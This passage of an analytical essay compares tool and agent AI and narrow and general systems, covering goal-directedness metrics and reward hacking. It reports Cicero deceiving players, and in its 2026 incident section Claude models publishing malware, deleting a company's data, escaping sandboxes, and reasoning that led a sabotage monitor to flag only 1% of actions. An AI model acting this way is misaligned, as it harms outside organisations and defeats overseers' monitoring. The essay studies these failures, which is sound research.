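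Karnofsky had already written out his idea as code in an exchange of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought that AGI had a considerable chance of killing everyone. In simplified form, the program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) works like this:

```
work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome, using the data
    score the outcome by what the user wants
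report the action with the highest score
```

The program's data and list of actions would be fixed in advance. Only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky imagined programmers copying the human method of prediction and running it on better hardware. The program might suggest rewriting its own code or buying more computers, but it couldn't do either.

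Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a "master function", a loop that repeatedly uses the predictor to find the best action towards a goal and then carries it out instead of reporting it. In his example, the loop sends whatever data over the internet would best reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", since a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded human. The danger would come from the predictor's existing knowledge of chemistry, computer networks and people, because the loop does not make the system more general. The same loop around Google Maps would not pose this danger.

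Tallinn suspected that Karnofsky's tool was either a narrow system, safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial such as programming, or a general one that seemed safe because the two men were picturing only narrow uses for it. Karnofsky denied that it had to be narrow, but they agreed that it would not be safe, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. Karnofsky worried more about a person using the tool to take over the world than about someone turning it into an agent by adding a loop, and he thought the first reckless person to switch one on would probably succeed in taking over. In that scenario, misuse of a general tool leads to catastrophe even though the tool is not an agent.

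### Problems with taking advice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, thought that tools sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky described them in English. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he identified four parts of the program that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan.

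Planning is harder than it looks from the code. Computer scientists took 30 years to work out that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, and they did it by inventing new algorithms. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code.

Explaining a plan is also difficult. If a chess computer recommends a move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, the user can't check unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. Human approval isn't much of a safeguard when people can't check the plan.

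A tool's explanation may also change what the user does. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will die soon whatever happens, because it predicts that the patient will respond by suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

Whether this can happen depends on what the program scores. Suppose plan A works 90% of the time when followed, but only half of users would follow it. Plan B works 60% of the time when followed, and 90% of users would follow it. A program that scores each plan on the assumption that the user follows it will recommend A. A program that scores its reports by their results will recommend B, because B succeeds 54% of the time overall and A only 45%. The second program could also raise its score by finding wording that makes more users follow its advice.

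Karnofsky's code scores the plan, not the report, so it does not reward manipulation. The engineer Eric Drexler later made a similar point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can optimise a system's advice without optimising it to make people accept it, but warned that competition might favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A company that trained an adviser on how often customers took its advice would lose the protection that Karnofsky's code provides.

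In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, described how a tool might become an agent without anyone intending it. The tool looks for the best plan its controller can carry out with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which could create an agent as a side effect or lead people to consult the tool constantly and do as it recommends.

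A commenter objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that a tool could follow those instructions by suggesting a plan and stopping, even if the plan would turn it into an agent. His argument requires a tool that can model itself as something people could use. Google Maps only compares routes, so it could not suggest becoming an agent. The argument therefore applies to general tools but hardly at all to narrow ones. Even with a general tool, someone would have to carry out the plan.

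### Why developers build agents

Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool partly because he thought nearly all software works that way. Yudkowsky disagreed, pointing out that a computer reallocates its memory without asking permission and a factory robot moves without first suggesting the movements to a worker. He thought people notice the software that gives advice because it is the software they interact with.

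The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will displace tools because agents are worth more and learn better. The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much improving one step can speed up a whole process. Suppose a program takes nine seconds to reach a decision and a person takes one second to approve it. If engineers cut the program's time to a tenth of a second, the person accounts for 91% of the remaining time, and no further improvement to the program can make the whole process more than 10% faster. So as the program improves, its owner gains more by removing the person.

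People who use an AI program can also make its results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern argues that a system needs less data if it can choose what to learn from. To find the point on a line where one category gives way to another, a system needs roughly 100 random examples to get within 1% of the line's length, and roughly 1,000 to get within 0.1%. If it chooses each example to halve the remaining stretch, it needs about 7 and 10. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data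 to learn when acting is useless, it should never do worse than a tool.

The economic argument is more convincing than the argument that agents learn better. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a neural network's selection of which parts of its input to focus on, and that kind of agency gives a system no access to the world. AlphaGo's games against itself affected only a simulated board, and its developers could have used the finished program just to suggest moves. The advantage in learning is a reason to let systems act during training, but it doesn't show that the finished product has to act.

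### The 2012 prediction

Soon after ChatGPT's release, people began to ask who had been right. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as possible. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense, which suggests that language models have supplied part of what Yudkowsky found missing from Karnofsky's code.

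Events since then have favoured Gwern. General chatbots came first and worked much as Karnofsky expected, answering questions and leaving the rest to the user. General agents soon followed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that by 2026 AI had translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. It had also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel without human direction. This work would have taken much longer if people had approved every step. Coding agents also work much as Tallinn described, with a loop that gets the next action from a general model, carries it out and feeds back the result.

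Karnofsky was right that general tools are possible, since the same models still serve as chatbots, but wrong to expect them to remain the default. He also told Tallinn that people would not connect such software to a system that could act until they were very confident that it was safe. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading companies were concentrating on general agents even though nobody knew how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour.

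### A general system without goals

Bengio and colleagues think developers should build a general system that is not an agent. They argue that an AI system needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to it. Removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control. A narrow system has limited intelligence in this sense, and Karnofsky's tool has limited affordances. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and very few affordances but could answer questions on any subject.

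They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to predict human text has no such preference. Companies then usually train the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly, which makes it goal-directed. By this test, an ordinary chatbot has goals, but it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition because it only reports and leaves all action to the user. His remark that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone is therefore less reassuring about chatbots than about Google Maps.

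A Scientist AI would consist of a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is. In principle, the probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, is an average over every theory T:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

A theory gets more weight if it is short and fits the data well. If two theories have equal weight, and one predicts that a new drug will harm patients while the other predicts that it won't, the system should report a 50% chance of harm. A system trained in the ordinary way might settle on one theory and report near certainty. Each question has only one correct probability, so an ideal system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Users could also ask for predictions about a world in which the system does not exist, so that it could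 not use an election forecast, for example, to sway the election.

This is a research plan, and a real neural network would only approximate those probabilities. Researchers have so far tried the methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of an agent. Somebody could write a program that keeps asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carries out the answers, as in Tallinn's loop from 14 years earlier. A malicious user could also ask it to design a biological weapon.

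Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they accept that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. Removing a general system's goals makes loss of control less likely, but the risk still depends on who uses the system and what they connect it to.

### Running narrow agents safely

Bengio and colleagues also consider narrow agents, such as self-driving systems. Developers can train an agent on limited data for a single task, or distil it from a general model by training it to imitate some of what that model does. They can also restrict its actions to its own field, such as driving a car or running the robots in a drug laboratory. If these limits make the risk of losing control small enough, such agents might be safe to operate.

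This is more cautious than the Singapore Consensus, which called the corresponding risk from a superhuman self-driving car negligible. But it is nearly as circular as defining narrow AI by its predictability, because someone still has to check that the limits hold. For example, a driving system distilled from a general model might retain knowledge it doesn't need for driving.

Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems could collude. Limits on each system separately may not hold for several systems that work together.

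### Many narrow systems together

Drexler thinks combining bounded systems is the best way to get general intelligence. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part, and some services develop new ones. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI could gradually take it over and speed up its own development. No single program would have to rewrite itself or pursue goals of its own, because stable systems would build other stable systems.

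Drexler's main example is translation. An AI translator turns one text into another and then stops. Its knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could be superhumanly broad, which would improve its translations, but training for quality and efficiency would direct all of that knowledge towards that one task. It might know enough to meet much of Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness without using any of that knowledge to plan. Drexler thinks the pull towards instrumental convergence comes from open-ended goals about the distant future, which a translator does not need.

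Whether Drexler's collection is general depends on what counts as one system. A thousand programs used separately are a thousand narrow systems, but if a coordinating program divides each request among the right ones, users have a single system that can do a thousand jobs and many combinations of them. Even ten services allow 1,000 three-step sequences, though most would be useless. With a coordinating program, the whole is general even though every part is narrow, and inspecting the parts separately would not reveal this. If the collection can also build any service it lacks, there is no fixed limit on the tasks it can do.

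A collection of AI systems can be general without being an agent. Drexler stresses that a group of intelligent systems need not pursue any common goal, although he accepts that organisations can be drawn towards instrumental goals such as acquiring resources. Genewein and colleagues describe how specialised systems could become a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, with aims that none of its members has. People might design such an agent, or it might emerge from a market in AI services. Narrow tools could therefore form a general agent if enough of their coordination were automatic.

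People can also coordinate narrow systems. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed how powerful a human team could become with narrow AI. Tallinn thought opponents could attack such a team in the areas its systems did not cover. Karnofsky thought it very likely that humans working with narrow systems would overtake the institute's research before anyone built AGI, and he considered the possibility that a team with advanced AI tools would develop superweapons and take control of the world's resources. In that case, the people would supply the breadth and the goals.

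Collusion is a separate problem, because it involves systems that people meant to keep apart or to use as checks on each other. Drexler argues that people can readily prevent it, even among superintelligent question-answering systems, because it is fragile. This seems right for narrow systems that differ from one another. To collude deliberately, systems need a way to communicate, a common aim and some idea of what the others will do, and a route planner and a protein-design model have none of these.

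Copies of one general model might have all three. Genewein and colleagues note that a collective could consist of copies of a single agent, which could coordinate closely and exchange information very quickly. They add that the members of today's collectives are often the same general model with different instructions, so their specialisation is superficial. Such a collective resembles Drexler's services from the outside, but its parts are general, and his reassurance about collusion is harder to apply.

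### Whether specialists will win

Drexler's picture depends partly on whether specialised systems are worth building. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and three other researchers argue that they are. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. They infer that a system with limited resources should do better if it spends them on fewer tasks. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for space in the network or pull its settings in conflicting directions. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and the researchers doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it.

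Goldfeder and colleagues say that even human intelligence is specialised. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, plays much worse than an ordinary chess program, and people think he is good at chess because they compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

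Both sides could be right about the brain, and that would not settle which kind of AI will be more useful. The No Free Lunch theorem covers all possible problems, including countless ones that have no pattern and that nobody would want to solve. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can improve performance.

Whether a specialist is worth building also depends on cost. Suppose a specialist costs $5 million to build, while an existing general model can do the same job less well for almost nothing. The specialist is worth building only if the improvement is worth more than $5 million. Better predictions of protein structures are probably worth that much, but better sorting of a small firm's invoices is not. Genewein and colleagues report that today's AI collectives often gain more from working in parallel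 than from specialising, and say it is unclear whether that will last.

Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about performance, their proposal would not keep AI narrow. They want a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't, and they would measure its progress by how fast it learns. Such a system would count as general-purpose under the International AI Safety Report's definition. They also favour systems that plan with a model of the world, which is a step towards agency. If such a system could learn hacking in an afternoon, having started as a specialist in proteins would do little to make it safe.

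## Tests of goal-directed behaviour in narrow and general systems

Most of the systems in these arguments are hypothetical, such as the robot that refuses to stop playing chess and the tool that suggests becoming an agent, but researchers have also observed real ones. Agents that could play only one video game have skilfully pursued the wrong goal, and in 2026 general agents broke into real companies' computers during safety tests.

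### Wrong goals in games

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained this way to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

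The agent did what its reward favoured. Suppose a course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and a run lasts two minutes. A boat that hits every target once and finishes earns 400 points, while a boat that circles past three targets every five seconds earns 720. DeepMind (2020) used the agent as an example of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the objective as written without achieving what its designers wanted.

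An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skill in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

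The two failures produced different scores. The boat scored very well on its reward, so the fault was in the reward. The CoinRun agent scored badly in the new levels, although its reward was exactly what the designers intended.

During training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same 10 points in every level, so the reward gave no reason to learn one rule over the other. If the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, an agent that always goes right can miss up to 2% of the coins, so its average can fall as low as 9.8 points. Langosco and colleagues found that even this small share of varied levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to get coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another method, in which an agent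 kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards.

It is also hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the program that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different wrong goals.

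Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, shows that a narrow system can also deceive people. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Meta's researchers fine-tuned a language model on more than 40,000 human games and combined it with a planning program that had learned partly by playing against itself. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Its developers had tried to make it honest, but *AI Deception* (2023), by Peter Park and colleagues, describes a game in which Cicero, playing as France, planned with Germany to attack England while promising to protect England.

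Cicero's overall goal was the one its developers intended, which was to play well. Deception was a means to that goal, as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict. Cicero is also less narrow than the other two systems, because its language model first learned from internet text. It could do only one job, but it did so by talking to people.

These systems went wrong without being general, and none did much harm. The boat and the CoinRun character existed only in software, and Cicero could only send messages and move pieces in Diplomacy, so the people it deceived lost a game. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game but warned that the underlying problem could lead to dangerous actions elsewhere. The same mistake in a real speedboat's software could kill people, but the boat, like a driverless car, could not prevent people from stopping it.

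### How to measure goal-directedness

The claim that the CoinRun agent had the goal of going right is an interpretation of its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to quantify such interpretations. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict what it will do. They then measure how much better those predictions are than random guesses.

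Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To measure how far the mouse is directed at the cheese, they give a value of 1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. They then need to predict how a mouse with this goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but real agents make mistakes, so they use a family of predictions with different levels of competence, β:

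P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β rises, it makes fewer mistakes. The value that best predicts the mouse in the example is ln 2, or about 0.69, at which the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

We then score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to the mouse's actual choice. For the best prediction this is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess assigns probability 1/2 to each direction and scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

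For a system that makes many decisions, the measure adds up the same comparison over all of them:

goal-directedness = max over β of E[Σ (ln P_β(action) − ln(1/k))]

Here P_β(action) is the predicted probability of the system's action in that situation, k is the number of actions available, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. In longer tasks, the prediction also accounts for how each action affects later decisions. If researchers don't know the system's goal, they can try many possible goals and keep the one that best predicts its actions.

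Doubling all the values in a goal does not change a system's score on the measure. A system scores zero if it acts at random or cannot affect the goal in question. If a chess engine's moves make no difference to whether people switch it off, its goal-directedness towards staying on is zero, however well it plays. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same 0.69 as one that always finds it, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

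Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that crosses a windy grid to reach a goal near a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the goal-directedness score of an agent that behaved optimally fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of behaving would succeed. When the program inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

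The scores are not enough to rank narrow and general systems, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. A mouse that makes four separate choices and finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.77, which is higher than the score of a mouse that makes one choice and always finds the cheese. A general agent usually makes more decisions and has more options than a game player, and it could score higher for that reason alone.

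Results also depend on which situations and goals researchers test. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the end of the level were in the same place, so researchers could not use the measure to tell which was the goal without testing new levels. A program that always does the same thing in the same situation can also count as perfectly directed towards its own actions, whatever they are, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They describe the score as evidence about a system and warn that a low score might only mean that researchers had overlooked the real goal.

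*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It identifies problems with this definition and with attempts to find goals by looking inside a model, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The measure does depend on the observer's choices, but it can still be useful because two people who agree on the goal, the setting and the available actions will calculate the same number. They may still disagree about which goal to test, which is the harder question for a general system.

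### How hard language models try

The mouse's score combines how well it can find cheese with how much it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose it can measure well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured badly but did its best would score 1, even if its towers were shorter than the first model's.

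Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. They estimated each model's ability by giving it parts of the larger tasks separately, such as finding the height of one block. The larger tasks were to choose the tallest blocks, divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite distractions and random errors, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

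Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, although no task involved more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully.

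The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable property of a model and not just a reaction to one task. Effort was also distinct from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement.

These models could discuss almost any subject, but many did not measure a block twice, so being general did not make them persistent. However, the experiment included no narrow systems for comparison and no models that reason at length before answering, and it tested only how well models pursued the goal in their instructions. The results are also old for this field, since agents were working on single tasks for more than a day by 2026.

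Success at a task is also weak evidence that a system has the right goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that this evidence gets weaker as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective might behave well for as long as that was useful to it. It also calls current evidence of deliberate scheming limited and often anecdotal. The CoinRun agent, however, passed its training levels with the wrong goal without scheming.

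### The 2026 test incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test computers connected. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public products.

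Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information it was looking for on its assigned target, so it attacked a real company with almost the same name and deleted some of that company's data. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but another configuration error prevented it from doing so. It then entered an outside organisation's systems.

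Anthropic judged the incidents more harshly as it learned more. In July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the first three as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It still found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

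The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, had warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which could keep tests from revealing dangerous abilities. In these incidents, harm occurred instead because Mythos 5 and the research model mistook the real world for a test, and Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for part of one.

Two other incidents in 2026 differed in how the models got online. In July, according to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the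 testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Models reached the outside world through a deliberate decision, through a mistake and by breaking out. Someone who thinks that application determines the risk can point to the first two cases, since people opened the connection. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. The OpenAI incident is harder to explain this way, because the models gained access that nobody had given them. If a system is skilled enough, the people who deploy it do not fully control what it can access.

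### What instructions and training changed

Anthropic later replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to what the model knew about its situation, keeping the model, and therefore its breadth, the same. In the original situation, Opus 4.7 continued to engage with the real company's systems in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed the company to be a long-established business made almost no difference. The rate fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was only reading. It fell to zero when the operator sent a direct message that access was prohibited.

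A clearer instruction would have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also put eight Claude models through simulated versions of these situations. In one, the model could complete an exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. In another set, it could finish ordinary software jobs only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

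| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in software jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

All eight models are general, but the rate at which they overstepped their limits in the software jobs ranged from 0% to 70%, so generality alone does not determine how often a system does this. Skill does not determine it either, since Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models and never tried to leave the sandbox. The kind of task also mattered, because the same model took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises.

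Anthropic suspects that the differences between models come mainly from reward hacking, which is specification gaming during training. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to exploit flawed rewards attacked in 38% of runs. If that explanation is right, general agents can fail for the same reason as the racing boat, but with much more serious results.

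The percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in real use. An automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in the simulated security exercise the models took severely harmful actions only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. However, Mythos 5 had wrongly drawn the same conclusion when it was on the real internet.

### What breadth added

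Mythos 5's broad knowledge clearly helped it get around obstacles that had nothing to do with computer security. To publish its software, it needed an account, which required an email address. After failing to get a phone number or the money to pay for one, it found an email service that did not ask for a number. A program that could only attack one kind of computer would have been unable to get past the registration page.

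The model's command of language also weakened oversight, which the CoinRun agent could not have done because it does not use language. Anthropic gave the record of the incident to an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

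But breadth also made it possible to stop some of these systems with words. Opus 4.7 could understand a message saying that access was prohibited, and the research model could work out that its target was real, whereas the system steering the racing boat could not have understood an instruction to finish the race. This supports Thorstad's suggestion that a system with wider knowledge may be better at noticing that it has misunderstood its task. Mythos 5 shows the limit of that suggestion, since it noticed early on that publishing the software would be wrong if it were on the real internet, but then found reasons to dismiss that concern.

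It is tempting to compare the games with the 2026 incidents and conclude that generality turned a harmless fault into a dangerous one. But the systems differ in other ways:

| System | Breadth | What it could act on | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat-racing agent | One game | A simulated boat | Nobody |
| CoinRun agent | One game | A simulated character | Nobody |
| Cicero | One game, played partly by talking | Messages and moves in the game | Players it misled |
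| Claude models in the 2026 incidents | Very many tasks | Computers connected to the internet | Real organisations and their users |

The Claude models were broader than the game players, but they were also more capable, had instructions to attack something and could reach the internet. Any of these could explain the greater harm. Computer worms, simple programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have done damage around the world without being general.

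Breadth can appear to cause harm when it has no effect of its own. Suppose narrow and general agents both cause damage in 20% of runs with internet access and in none without it. If companies connect 60% of their general agents to the internet but only 10% of their narrow ones, 12% of runs with general agents will cause damage, compared with 2% of runs with narrow agents. General agents would look six times as dangerous, but only because companies gave more of them internet access.

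### A test that would separate them

None of these experiments varied how general the system was while keeping the task and access the same. The replays changed what a single model knew, the simulated tests compared general models with one another, and the game experiments used only narrow agents.

A better experiment would start with a job that narrow and general agents can both do, such as repairing faults in one kind of software. Researchers would train some agents on that job alone, some on ten kinds of work and some on a hundred. They would test each agent's breadth with unrelated tasks, in case it had kept abilities from a general model. They would then compare agents that were about equally good at the repairs, giving each the same tools, time and instructions.

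In a sealed simulation, the researchers would give each agent some software repairs that it could complete only by crossing a clearly stated boundary. Some runs would have no way across, some an open route, and some a route that required skills unrelated to software repair. The researchers would record how often an agent tried to cross, how often it succeeded and how much it could affect afterwards. They would count attempts and successes separately because a system that often tries but never succeeds poses a different problem from one that rarely tries but usually succeeds.

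If risk depends on application, narrow and general agents should take a route past a limit about equally often when all of them are able to use it. More general agents should take it more often if generality itself matters. If they did so only when the route required other skills, that would mean generality makes agents better at overstepping limits but not more inclined to.

The experiment would need many separately trained agents at each level of breadth. About 120 runs per agent would usually be enough to distinguish an agent that crosses in 15% of runs from one that crosses in 30%. But the eight Claude models, all of them general, differed by far more than that in the sandbox test. If researchers compared only one narrow agent with one general agent, they could easily mistake a difference in training for an effect of breadth.

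Because the experiment holds skill and access fixed, it measures only the direct effect of breadth. In practice, breadth may also affect skill and access. Training on many kinds of work can make a system more skilled at each of them, and companies have more reason to give a system access if it can do many jobs. The experiment could therefore find no direct effect even if making systems more general made accidents more common. In that case, regulators could prevent many of the accidents by restricting access, unless the systems were skilled enough to get it for themselves.

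## Biology: specialised design tools, general models and the two combined

Biology offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between narrow and general systems because it has powerful models of both kinds. Biological design tools produce predictions or designs, while general language models can explain and plan experiments and suggest why they failed. The main worry about both is misuse, which does not require a system to have its own goals.

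### Whether narrow expertise is enough

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow expertise "in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster." For example, it says an expert with bad intentions would not need AGI to develop a new biological weapon, only a model that is very good at biology. AI progress has been uneven, with models far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. If that continues, Transformer expects the first dangers to whole societies to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else. But it accepts that loss of control depends on AGI.

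Some of this argument's examples show only that AI can be dangerous before it reaches AGI, not that narrow systems are dangerous. They include the flattery that GPT-4o gave its users and the possibility that a model could help non-experts build a dirty bomb. GPT-4o is a general-purpose system, and so are most models that could coach a beginner through a complicated project. The biological expert with a specialised model is an example of danger from a narrow system.

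The article compares such a model to a gun in the hands of a toddler. The comparison leaves out a lot of work, because someone has to make a design before it can do anything, whereas a gun only needs its trigger pulled. The tool can be narrow because the expert in the example has to supply the plan, the laboratory skill and the judgement about which designs to try.

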